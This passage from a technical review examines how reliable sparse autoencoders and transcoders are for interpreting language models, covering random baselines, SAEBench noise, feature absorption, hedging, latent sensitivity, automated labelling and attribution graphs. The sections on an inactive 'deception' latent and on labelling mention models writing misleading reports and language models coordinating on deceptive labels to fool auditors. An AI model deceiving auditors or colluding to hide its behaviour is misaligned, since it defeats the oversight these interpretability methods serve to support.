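The softly frozen baseline matches fully trained SAEs on editing and nearly matches them on reconstruction, but the fully frozen versions fall well short on both. Korznikov and colleagues' summary that the baselines match fully trained SAEs is therefore too broad. On probing, the frozen decoder trails by 0.01 with one latent and by 0.05 with five. Its directions were not completely random, because the researchers drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. With uniformly random directions, its explained variance was only 0.457.

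Labelling scores were also close. For BatchTopK SAEs, the average was 0.88 with a softly frozen decoder and 0.90 with full training. But labelling and probing both test when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder, and training could still adjust the encoder in both versions with a restricted decoder. The frozen encoder is therefore the fairer control for these two tests, and it did worse on both. Only about 30% of its latents had labelling scores above 0.7. The similar scores with a restricted decoder do support the narrower point that a good label is no evidence about the latent's decoder direction, which matters to anyone who uses that direction to steer the model.

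At other layers, the editing test barely separates a trained SAE from a useless one. The score is the average of two parts, success in changing the chosen fact and success in leaving the others alone. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and ideally 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, fully trained SAEs scored 0.51 and fully frozen ones 0.49. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen SAE had collapsed and explained none of the variance, yet it scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE of the same design. Similar scores at these layers are therefore poor evidence that random SAEs can edit facts, and a good reason not to use this test there to show that an SAE works.

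Statistical tests also give evidence against the versions performing equally well. Across the layers and models, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison had only three training runs per version, so the tests could easily have missed a real difference in the other comparisons.

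### How much can a softly frozen decoder learn?

The softly frozen version is the most striking control, because it does nearly as well as full training on several measures. Korznikov and colleagues take this as support for "lazy training", the idea that SAEs reach good scores through vanishingly small adjustments to random directions. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows more than small adjustments, however. It corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If w₀ is the starting direction, training can produce

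w = 0.8w₀ + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to w₀. Training can choose u freely, so it can point u at a feature, and w then has a similarity of 0.6 with that feature. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. A softly frozen latent can therefore be about 29 times as close to a feature as a random one.

It can do slightly better by starting from the best of many random directions. Among 73,728 of them, the one nearest to a given feature would have a similarity of about 0.09, and training could raise this to

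0.8 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.996 ≈ 0.67

This is just below the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose required before they counted latents from two SAEs as the same.

Korznikov and colleagues instead calculate the probability that any of the random starting directions has a similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature, which is below 10⁻³¹⁵. A softly frozen latent therefore has practically no chance of matching an arbitrary feature exactly. But a latent with a similarity of 0.6 has still learned a good deal about the feature, and the encoder, which has no such restriction, can learn exactly when the latent should fire.

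They also tightened the restriction for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12, which better shows how much the remaining freedom matters. The next table shows these results alongside the fully trained and fully frozen versions from their main comparison, all with uniformly random starting directions. The second column gives the highest similarity a latent could reach with a feature at right angles to its starting direction.

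| Required similarity to start | Highest similarity to feature | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 1.00 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 (fully frozen) | 0.00 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Explained variance falls at every step. Editing changes little until the last step, when the decoder can no longer move at all and the score drops from 0.681 to 0.562. So editing depends heavily on the small movements that the restriction allows, and the softly frozen SAE is not a random one. The table also supports part of the original criticism, that a good editing score does not show that the decoder directions match the model's features. A latent restricted to 0.95 can hardly point at the feature it is supposed to represent,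 yet these SAEs edit facts almost as well as fully trained ones.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE train the three restricted versions on the same data, use several seeds where possible, and report the gap on each measure separately.

*TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which applies an SAE to a model of patients' disease histories, compares the SAE with random directions. The random directions left 67% of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.2% for the SAE. But they did better than the SAE on some measures of how selectively a unit responds to particular conditions. Readers could not have known this from the SAE's selectivity scores alone.

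### An audit of SAEBench

Most researchers compare SAEs with a set of tests called SAEBench. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six of its measures. To estimate their noise, Chanin ran each one five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the test's random seed. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the scores of two SAEs tested once each must differ by about 3.93s for the difference to be reliable at the usual 95% level.

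| Measure | What it tests | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Whether a few latents can predict a property of the text, on 5 data sets | 0.035 (one latent) |
| sae-probes | The same, on 113 data sets and with more careful fitting | 0.004 (one latent) |
| Automated labelling | Whether a language model can predict from a label where the latent fires | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents alters one fact and leaves related facts alone | 0.004 |
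| Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) | Whether removing latents makes a biased classifier less biased | 0.031 (10 latents) |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing latents damages one classifier and spares similar ones | 0.083 (50 latents) |

The average TPP score with 50 latents was only 0.094, so nearly any difference between two SAEs on this measure could be noise. On sparse probing, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.72 and the one with a frozen decoder scored 0.69, a gap smaller than the 0.035 needed to distinguish a real difference from noise in a single comparison. Korznikov's group averaged three training runs, which reduces the noise, but the scores of the fully trained SAEs still varied by about as much as the gap. The two kinds of SAE may therefore seem to match partly because the test is imprecise. Running the same comparison with sae-probes would be a good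 way to check.

A precise test can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the artificial data from SynthSAEBench, which he had helped create, and built artificial versions of three of the tests. For each test, he computed the rank correlation between the SAEs' scores and how closely their directions matched the true features. This correlation is 1 if both measures put the SAEs in the same order and −1 if the orders are reversed.

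Sparse probing did reasonably well. When the property to predict combined features, some too rare for the SAEs to learn, the correlation was between 0.55 and 0.82. The test was less useful for telling good SAEs from better ones. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE could predict a single common feature with more than 99% accuracy, even though the average similarity between their directions and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

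TPP scores had a correlation of −0.03 with SAE quality at the standard setting of 10 latents. The correlation was higher (0.42) when the test used features that were too rare for the SAEs to have learned, which is the opposite of what should happen. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 at the same setting, but −0.64 when the test removed 500 latents, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true features. At the standard setting, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

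The same two measures, SCR and TPP, failed on a real language model. Chanin trained four SAEs of different kinds on Gemma 2 2B and tested them at 28 points during training. When the tests removed 500 latents, scores on both measures fell as training went on. Training longer doesn't guarantee better latents, but a measure that gives higher scores to barely trained SAEs is hard to defend. Chanin recommends against using either measure.

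The remaining measures could often distinguish very different SAEs but not similar ones. Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in their number of nested levels, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the four versions with any confidence. Four of those measured reconstruction, two came from sae-probes, and one came from RAVEL. On several of the others, a different version scored best with each seed. The average rank correlation between measures was also lower for the similar SAEs, at 0.08 compared with 0.44 for the very different ones.

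Squared reconstruction error separated the autoencoders most clearly, but the Matching Pursuit result shows why it cannot replace the other tests. Sae-probes was the most reliable measure of latent quality, probably because it uses many data sets. An auditor can use sae-probes to reject a poor SAE, but should not use a small difference in score to choose between two similar ones.

The audit also has gaps. Automated labelling and RAVEL need real language, so Chanin could not compare them with known features, and the training experiments used only one language model.

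### Controlling false discoveries

These tests score a whole SAE, but an auditor usually wants to know which latents are related to a particular behaviour. Searching a large dictionary produces many accidental matches. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies model-X knockoffs to this problem. This statistical method aims to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of selected latents with no real association with the outcome.

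The example uses 4,096 film-review sentences that people had labelled positive or negative, and an SAE on the small model Pythia-70M. The method has four steps:

1. **Choose candidates.** Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 latents, because the next step requires more sentences than latents.
2. **Make a knockoff of each latent.** A knockoff is an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other latents as the original does. The procedure generates it without using the sentiment labels, so it can have no link to sentiment beyond what it shares with the real latents.
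3. **Let each latent compete with its knockoff.** A single classifier predicts sentiment from all 1,024 variables and gives each one a weight. A latent's score, W, is the size of its own weight minus the size of its knockoff's.
4. **Set the threshold.** For a target of 10%, the threshold is the smallest t for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

The last step works because a latent with no association is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of latents that score far below their knockoffs therefore estimates how many latents with no association score above theirs by the same margin.

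Enkhbayar obtained a threshold of 0.158, which 129 latents passed. At most 11 latents can have lost by that margin, since (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093 but (1 + 12)/129 is 0.101, which exceeds the 10% limit. If the method's assumptions hold, no more than 10% of the selected latents will be false on average, or about 13 of the 129. That average is over many repetitions, so this set could contain more.

The main assumption is that the knockoffs imitate the latents correctly. Enkhbayar generated them as if the latents followed a normal distribution. But SAE latents are often exactly zero and, in most designs, never negative, so the imitation is imperfect and the real error rate could exceed 10%. Tests on artificial data with known associations could measure any excess.

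Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the candidates are noise or accidental correlations. This doesn't follow, because the method limits false discoveries but not missed ones. If two latents carry nearly the same information about sentiment, the classifier may give most of the weight to one, and the other can fail the test although it is just as relevant. Large dictionaries often split a concept in this way. The test also excluded the 32,256 less active latents, which are the most likely to matter to an auditor looking for rare behaviour.

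A latent that passes the knockoff test is associated with the labels people gave the sentences. As Enkhbayar acknowledges, this need not mean that the language model uses the latent. An SAE trained on a random network could have a latent that fires only on the word "terrible". That latent would be associated with negative reviews and could pass the test, even though the network had learned nothing about reviews.

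## Do the features fire when they should, and are their names right?

A reader of an SAE explanation usually sees only labels, such as "negative review" or "deception", next to the latents that fired. The reader can rely on these labels only if each latent fires whenever its concept is present and each label describes what makes its latent fire. Both conditions often fail, even for latents that look clear.

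### Absorption

If a language model represents both "short" and "starts with S", an accurate SAE would use two latents on the word "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed in *A is for Absorption* that training favours using only one. In what they call feature absorption, the "short" latent also supplies the "starts with S" direction, and the "starts with S" latent stays inactive, although it fires on most other words that start with S.

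Suppose f₁ is the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "short" is then f₁ + f₂, and an SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

1 × f₁ + 1 × f₂ = f₁ + f₂

1.41 × (f₁ + f₂)/1.41 = f₁ + f₂

As with (3, 4), the single latent rebuilds the activation just as well at a lower penalty, since the total strength is 1.41 instead of 2. In a TopK SAE, using one latent instead of two leaves room for another. To keep the general latent off on "short", its encoder only has to subtract f₂. The rule (f₁ − f₂) · x gives the latent a strength of 1 on an ordinary S word, where x = f₁, and 0 on "short".

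The two features don't have to occur together every time. In one toy experiment, the specific feature occurred without the general one in 5% of cases, but when both were present, the general latent still fired at only about two thirds of its usual strength.

Chanin and colleagues found the "short" example in a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B. The main "starts with S" latent had an F1 score of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". The latent that fired instead had a similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, but its weak alignment was offset by firing about five times as strongly. Removing this latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the right letter, while removing everything in it except the "starts with S" direction had almost no effect. The model was therefore using the first-letter information even though the latent that supposedly tracked it was inactive.

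To measure how often this happens, they took words whose first letter a probe identified correctly. They then counted those on which every main latent for that letter was inactive and one other latent clearly carried the information. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The count is conservative because it excludes words on which the main latent fires weakly or several other latents share the information.

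Bussmann and colleagues applied this kind of test to SAEs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, and found an absorption rate of 49% for BatchTopK and 5% for Matryoshka. They also found absorption outside spelling. In a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. Someone who checked only the latent for female words might conclude that the model did not treat "Lily" as a female name.

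Rates from different papers may not be comparable. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test to families of concepts and reports complete and partial absorption separately. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for nearly the opposite failure, in which the specific latents disappear and only the general one remains. In their model, each active member of a family, such as apple or pear, consists of a shared "fruit" direction plus a part of its own with size α. If k members are active at once, giving each its own latent costs λk, where λ is the penalty for each active latent. Using only the "fruit" latent costs λ plus a squared error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

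λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active members and 0.33 for four. The formula compares only the two extremes, and a real SAE can mix them. On artificial data, trained TopK SAEs came close to the predicted switch in 12 of 16 settings. With this kind of absorption, an auditor would see "fruit" and miss "apple".

### Hedging and the wrong L0

A narrower SAE has less absorption but more hedging. If two features are correlated and only one has a latent, that latent also picks up some of the other feature. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) traces this to the reconstruction error.

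When an SAE has only one latent for two features, one general and one specific, training can mix them in that latent. Suppose the general feature occurs alone in 30% of activations and together with the specific one in 10%. A latent that points exactly along the general feature has an average squared error of 0.10. Turning it about 17 degrees towards the specific feature lowers the error to 0.07, so training turns it that way. If the two features tend to exclude each other, the latent instead acquires a negative amount of the specific feature.

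| | Absorption (first-letter kind) | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | A general latent stops firing where a specific one fires | One latent mixes two correlated features |
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Pressure for accurate reconstruction |
| Required relation | One feature implies the other, at least usually | Any correlation |
| Worse in | Wider SAEs | Narrower SAEs |
| Where the information goes | Into another latent | Into a latent for something else |

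To measure hedging in real SAEs, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had been mixing in a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should shift along the new one's. They compared this shift with what they would expect by chance. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it did not reach zero in any SAE, even with 65,536 latents.

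The Matryoshka design therefore lowers absorption but increases hedging, because its small inner dictionaries are in effect narrow SAEs. Giving these dictionaries less weight in training improved several scores, including probing, but did not eliminate absorption or hedging.

An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if too few can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) made artificial data from 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 (average number of active latents) of 11 recovered all 50 features. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but with an L0 of 5 every latent was a mixture. The SAE with an L0 of 5 still had a lower squared error (2.73) than one built from the true features and held to the same L0 (4.88), so choosing between them by reconstruction error would mean rejecting the correct dictionary.

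Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, but researchers can look for it roughly by measuring how similar the decoder directions are, because mixing makes them more alike. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average similarity between directions rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200, and probing worked best near the same point. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so they may contain many mixed latents.

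But an L0 of 200 is probably not right for every latent, because a single L0 for the whole SAE can be too low for some latents and too high for others. At an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma 2 2B seemed cleaner than before, while others seemed more mixed. In the absorption study, the best first-letter latents came from SAEs with an L0 between 25 and 100, depending on the layer, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0 settings.

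### An inactive "deception" latent

Suppose a latent labelled "deception" stays inactive while a model writes a misleading financial report. The model may be honest, or a narrower latent for misleading figures may be firing instead, under a label such as "financial figures" that gives an auditor no reason to look at it. Or the dictionary may have no latent for this kind of deception, and a little of it may be mixed into several others. Chanin and colleagues warn against relying on latents to completely track deceptive behaviour.

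The auditor could search for other latents whose decoder directions contain some of the "deception" direction. These are hard to find because the overlap is usually small. In the first-letter study, most absorbing latents had a similarity of 0.05 to 0.15 with the general direction. Among 16,384 random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to the general direction would have a similarity of about 0.08 by chance.

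Another approach is to list the specific latents that belong under each general one. Researchers often pair two latents as parent and child if the parent is active nearly every time the child is. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule produces false pairs. It made a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" a child of a latent for times such as "today" and "morning", because the time latent also fired weakly on the political words. The rule also misses fully absorbed pairs, because their parent is inactive whenever the child fires. The paper adds a second condition, that both decoder directions must point towards the child's concept, and builds an SAE that enforces both conditions. Its absorption scores match or improve on those of earlier designs, but finding the concept's direction still requires a probe.

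### Testing latents on new text

People usually judge a latent by the passages on which it fires most strongly, but those passages cannot show how often it fails to fire on similar text. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 passages that activated it and asked for ten new ones of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it fires. They left the latent's label out of the prompt so that a bad label could not make a good latent look unreliable.

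The main test used a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Most latents did well, but of the 1,347 with a labelling score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Chance probably explains some of the 82, because with only ten passages, a latent that fires on 70% of such passages overall would fire on five or fewer about 15% of the time. It would almost never fire on two or fewer, so chance is a less likely explanation for the 23.

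Bad test passages do not seem to explain the failures. Human judges, who did not know which passages were which, rated 79% of the new passages that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of passages that did activate it.

The whole dictionary could be worse than this sample. Tian and colleagues tested only latents that fired often enough to supply 15 examples in 2 million tokens and still fired on shortened passages. These requirements excluded 79% of the latents they had drawn. In all seven SAE designs they compared, average sensitivity also fell as the SAEs became wider.

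Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, looked for the cause in TopK SAEs. They paraphrased texts and checked whether the latents active on the original stayed active. On GPT-2, going from 3,072 latents to 12,288 while also raising k lowered the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.650 to 0.585. Common latents stayed above 0.95. To separate the two changes, the researchers trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of k:

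| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active latents (k) | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Sensitivity of rare latents | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width | 3,072 | 6,144 | 12,288 |
| Sensitivity of rare latents | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Raising k lowered sensitivity by 14.8 percentage points, while changing the width made little difference. With a larger k, the scores near the TopK cutoff are closer together, so a small change in wording can drop a latent below other latents even if its own score hardly changes. Of the active latents nearest the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. Reconstruction improved as k rose, so measuring it would not have revealed the loss of sensitivity.

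Huang and colleagues then added a training term. If a latent is active on the original text, the term pushes it to rank above its closest competitors on the paraphrase. This raised the sensitivity of rare latents by 8.83 points on new texts. The latents they call rare fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations, though, thousands of times more often than the rarest latents in other studies. They also trained on at most 10 million tokens, far fewer than public SAEs use. And some latents that stopped firing on the paraphrase may have been tracking a particular word that the paraphrase left out, in which case it was correct for them to stop.

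These results complicate the advice to use a higher L0, because in a TopK SAE a higher k may reduce mixing but make rare latents less dependable. An auditor can at least check how far a latent's activation was above the cutoff before relying on that latent.

People can also change an SAE's readings on purpose. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that tiny changes to the input can do this while barely affecting the target model's own activations.

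### How labels earn high scores

A labelled explanation depends on at least three opaque networks: the target model, the SAE and the language model that writes the labels. A language model, sometimes the same one, also scores the labels. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes three common scoring methods. In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly a latent fires on each token. In detection, it predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the latent fires on a highlighted token.

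All three score a label by how well it predicts when the latent fires, so a label that is too broad can score well, as in the "stop" example. How well it scores depends on which passages the scorer has to tell apart. Suppose a latent fires only on the word "troponin", and the labeller writes "heart attacks" because every example is about one. If the scorer uses this label to separate ten of these examples from ten random web pages, it will probably get all 20 right. The scorer would do badly if the other ten passages were about heart attacks but did not mention troponin.

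Labels that are too broad seem to be a problem. In preliminary experiments, Tian and colleagues found that adding a latent's label to the prompt for new passages made those passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too broad.

A high score also doesn't establish how the latent affects the target model's output. As the experiments with frozen decoders showed, a latent can have a good label even when its decoder direction is random. Some researchers therefore use a stricter test of whether the label predicts the effect of changing the latent.

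### Finding where the labelling went wrong

A low score is ambiguous too. The latent may have no clear meaning, or it may have one that the labeller missed. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a tool to tell these apart and tried it with three experts on an SAE with 16,384 latents. Three language models label each latent, and three measures score each label. People then look at the passages and sort the latents into five categories:

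- **Well explained:** the labels describe what the passages share.
- **Noisy activation:** the latent fires on unrelated passages.
- **Incoherent splitting:** two latents divide one concept without a clear boundary.
- **Missed syntax:** the labels overlook a shared surface pattern, such as a suffix.
- **Missed context:** the labels overlook a shared topic or tone.

Noisy activation and incoherent splitting are faults in the SAE, so better labels cannot fix them. The last two categories are labelling faults, which a new prompt alone might fix.

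Because nobody knows the correct labels, Kim and colleagues treat agreement among the three labellers as a sign of reliability. They also use several scores and human judgement, since language models may share biases. But people label only a small sample, and a classifier trained on their decisions sorts the rest, so most latents still depend on another model. Kim and colleagues also cite evidence that language models can coordinate on deceptive labels, so an auditor who suspects a model of deception should not let it label its own latents.

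### Judging latents without labels

Paulo and Belrose test latents without using labels. They show a judge five passages, four of which activate a latent, and ask which is the odd one out. On 56 latents from a small language model, SmolLM2 135M, people chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. About a third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. The human judges were the researchers themselves, but a language model's scores agreed closely with theirs (rank correlation 0.85).

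The test also showed that a latent's meaning can depend on how strongly it fires. In one version, all five passages activated the latent, four of them very strongly and one very weakly. A language model picked out the weak one 51% of the time, so weak activations often look different from strong ones. A label based on a latent's strongest examples may therefore not fit the passages that activate it weakly.

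This test does not need a labeller, but it cannot detect absorption. A word that starts with T stands out among four that start with S, whether or not the latent also fires on "short". The test shows that the passages on which a latent fires have something in common, but it does not measure how many similar passages the latent misses.

Human annotations, where they exist, can help answer both questions. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched the latents of image-model SAEs to concepts that people had marked in the images, then checked the matches by altering those attributes. Larger dictionaries sometimes did worse. Few such annotations exist for a concept like deception.

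### Fired, present or absent

The safest claim is that a latent fired on a particular passage, because anyone with the target model and the SAE can repeat the calculation. But this claim is about the SAE, and the latent might not fire on a paraphrase of the passage.

To conclude that the concept was present, an auditor also needs the label to be right and the latent to stay inactive on passages that resemble the concept without containing it. The auditor can test this by writing such passages, for example heart attack reports that don't mention troponin.

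The claim that the concept was absent is the least secure. It requires the dictionary to contain a latent for the concept, and that latent to fire on every form the concept takes, with no narrower latent replacing it. Suppose that a "deception" latent fires on 50% of deceptive passages and 1% of honest ones. The 50% is close to what the BatchTopK absorption rate for first letters would imply, but nobody has established such a figure for deception. For an auditor who starts out 50% sure that a passage is deceptive, the probabilities become

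latent fires: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.01) ≈ 0.98

latent stays inactive: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.99) ≈ 0.34

A passage is almost certainly deceptive if the latent is active, but there is still a one in three chance that it is deceptive if the latent is inactive. To reduce that chance to 5%, the latent would have to miss no more than about 5% of deceptive passages.

In the first-letter study, SAEs with a high L0 tended to have latents that missed little but gave many false alarms. Such a latent would be better evidence when inactive than when active, but only for the forms of deception on which someone had measured how often it misses.

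## Can experiments on the original model make up for the autoencoder's opacity?

A latent can have an accurate label and fire whenever it should, yet play no part in the target model's answer. In practice, researchers therefore respond to the objection that the autoencoder is opaque mainly by changing the latent's contribution inside the target model and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

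### The Dallas experiment

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. To investigate, they used a transcoder instead of an SAE, but its latents also come from a second network, so the same worry about opacity applies. The latents suggested that the model did both, with one path running from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin" and another going directly from "Dallas" to the answer.

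They then tested the path through "Texas" on Claude itself by inhibiting groups of latents, setting them to a negative multiple of their original strength. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Claude named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made Claude give answers that weren't capitals.

In the best-known test, researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find latents for another state, California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" latents and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

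The test is partly independent of the transcoder, as Šekrst and Geld argue, because a transcoder that misrepresented Claude's computation would tend to predict effects that did not appear in Claude's answers. A false hypothesis would also seldom pass this test, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from saying "Austin", but few would make it say "Sacramento".

The latents still came from the transcoder, so the experiment shows only that a particular set of directions, at a given strength, can change the answer from one state's capital to another's. The set might leave out part of the model's own representation of California or include something else, and some of its latents might be mislabeled.

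Some of the effects inside the network were also almost bound to appear. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, gives the example of a latent A that excites B, which excites C. Inhibiting A weakens B "for free", because the experiment relies on the same fixed weights the researchers used to calculate the link. Only the later effects, on C and on the output, test the hypothesis. The output "Sacramento" is therefore good evidence, though the weakening of "Texas" may be poor evidence.

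### Attribution graphs

The hypothesis about Dallas came from an attribution graph, a diagram of how latents influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues build the graph in four steps:

1. **Train a substitute for the MLPs.** A cross-layer transcoder learns to imitate the outputs of all the MLPs. Each latent reads from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, about 235 of them active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.
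2. **Correct the substitute for one prompt.** Error nodes add back whatever the transcoder missed. The researchers also copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed. They call the result the local replacement model.
3. **Calculate the links.** The strength of a link is the activity of the source latent multiplied by a weight that is fixed for that prompt. All the links into a latent add up to its input.
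4. **Prune the graph.** Removing nodes with little influence on the output typically makes the graph ten times smaller and reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20%.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the corrected local replacement model behaves exactly like the original only on that prompt, because the error terms are specific to the input. The correction guarantees this match, so it is no evidence that the mechanism is right. Without the correction, the replacement for a small 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, although the researchers had left out the easiest ones.

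Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from latents or from the prompt's tokens, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. Replacement is the share of the influence on the output that someone can trace all the way back to the prompt. For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues give these scores:

| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
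|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate one for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The replacement score is lower than the completeness score because gaps accumulate along a path. If 80% of the input at each step is readable, 64% remains readable after two steps and 41% after four. On another example prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Combining those lengths with the completeness scores gives about 0.60 and 0.40, close to the replacement scores in the table.

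The scores take the attention patterns as given, which can hide the most interesting part of the computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose "(B) 1945" as the year World War II ended, the graph showed that it answered "B" because a latent for tokens following "(b)" was active, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. In another case, Claude refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what triggered the refusal.

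Lindsey and colleagues report "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. For a safety audit, this makes a failure to find anything hard to interpret. Suppose that the method would expose a dangerous mechanism in a quarter of the cases where one exists, and never raised a false alarm. An auditor who began with a suspicion of 50% and found nothing would then have a suspicion of

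(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 0.43

Lindsey and colleagues similarly say that finding no problems would justify only a very modest increase in confidence that a model is safe.

Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because Anthropic does not publish the model's weights. But several groups have re-implemented the method for open models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts attribution graphs.

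### The right output from the wrong mechanism

A transcoder can match an MLP's output and still compute it in a different way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a small example:

1. The target model takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It uses two neurons per number, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU sets negative values to zero.
2. A transcoder trained on ordinary data learns almost exactly these neurons.
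3. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5% of the training data.
4. The transcoder learned an additional latent that fires on p and produces the whole output at once. Its latents for the first three numbers shifted so that they no longer fired on p.

The target model treats p like any other input, so the new latent is an artefact. It arises from the sparsity penalty, because computing the output for p faithfully takes three active latents, while memorising it takes only one. Comparing outputs on p would not expose the difference, because both versions return (1, 1, 1).

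A small change to the input does expose it. Suppose that the strength of the memorised latent is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which is 1 at p, and that someone lowers the first number from 1 to 0.9. The outputs for the first three numbers become

target model: (0.9, 1, 1)

transcoder: (0.9, 0.9, 0.9)

All three outputs depend on the first number in the transcoder, but only one does in the target model. Olah added a penalty for differences between the two models' Jacobians, the tables of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. The memorised latent disappeared, although some other latents remained slightly distorted. Olah calls these results very preliminary and doubts that matching the Jacobians perfectly is desirable in real models, where superposition probably adds many small dependencies that are not part of the mechanism.

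Olah considers SAEs safer in this respect because they describe what a layer contains, not how it computes. He thinks an SAE will not mislead people about what an activation contains if its latents are clear and explain the activation well. This seems too generous, because the single latent in the (3, 4) example could be an artefact.

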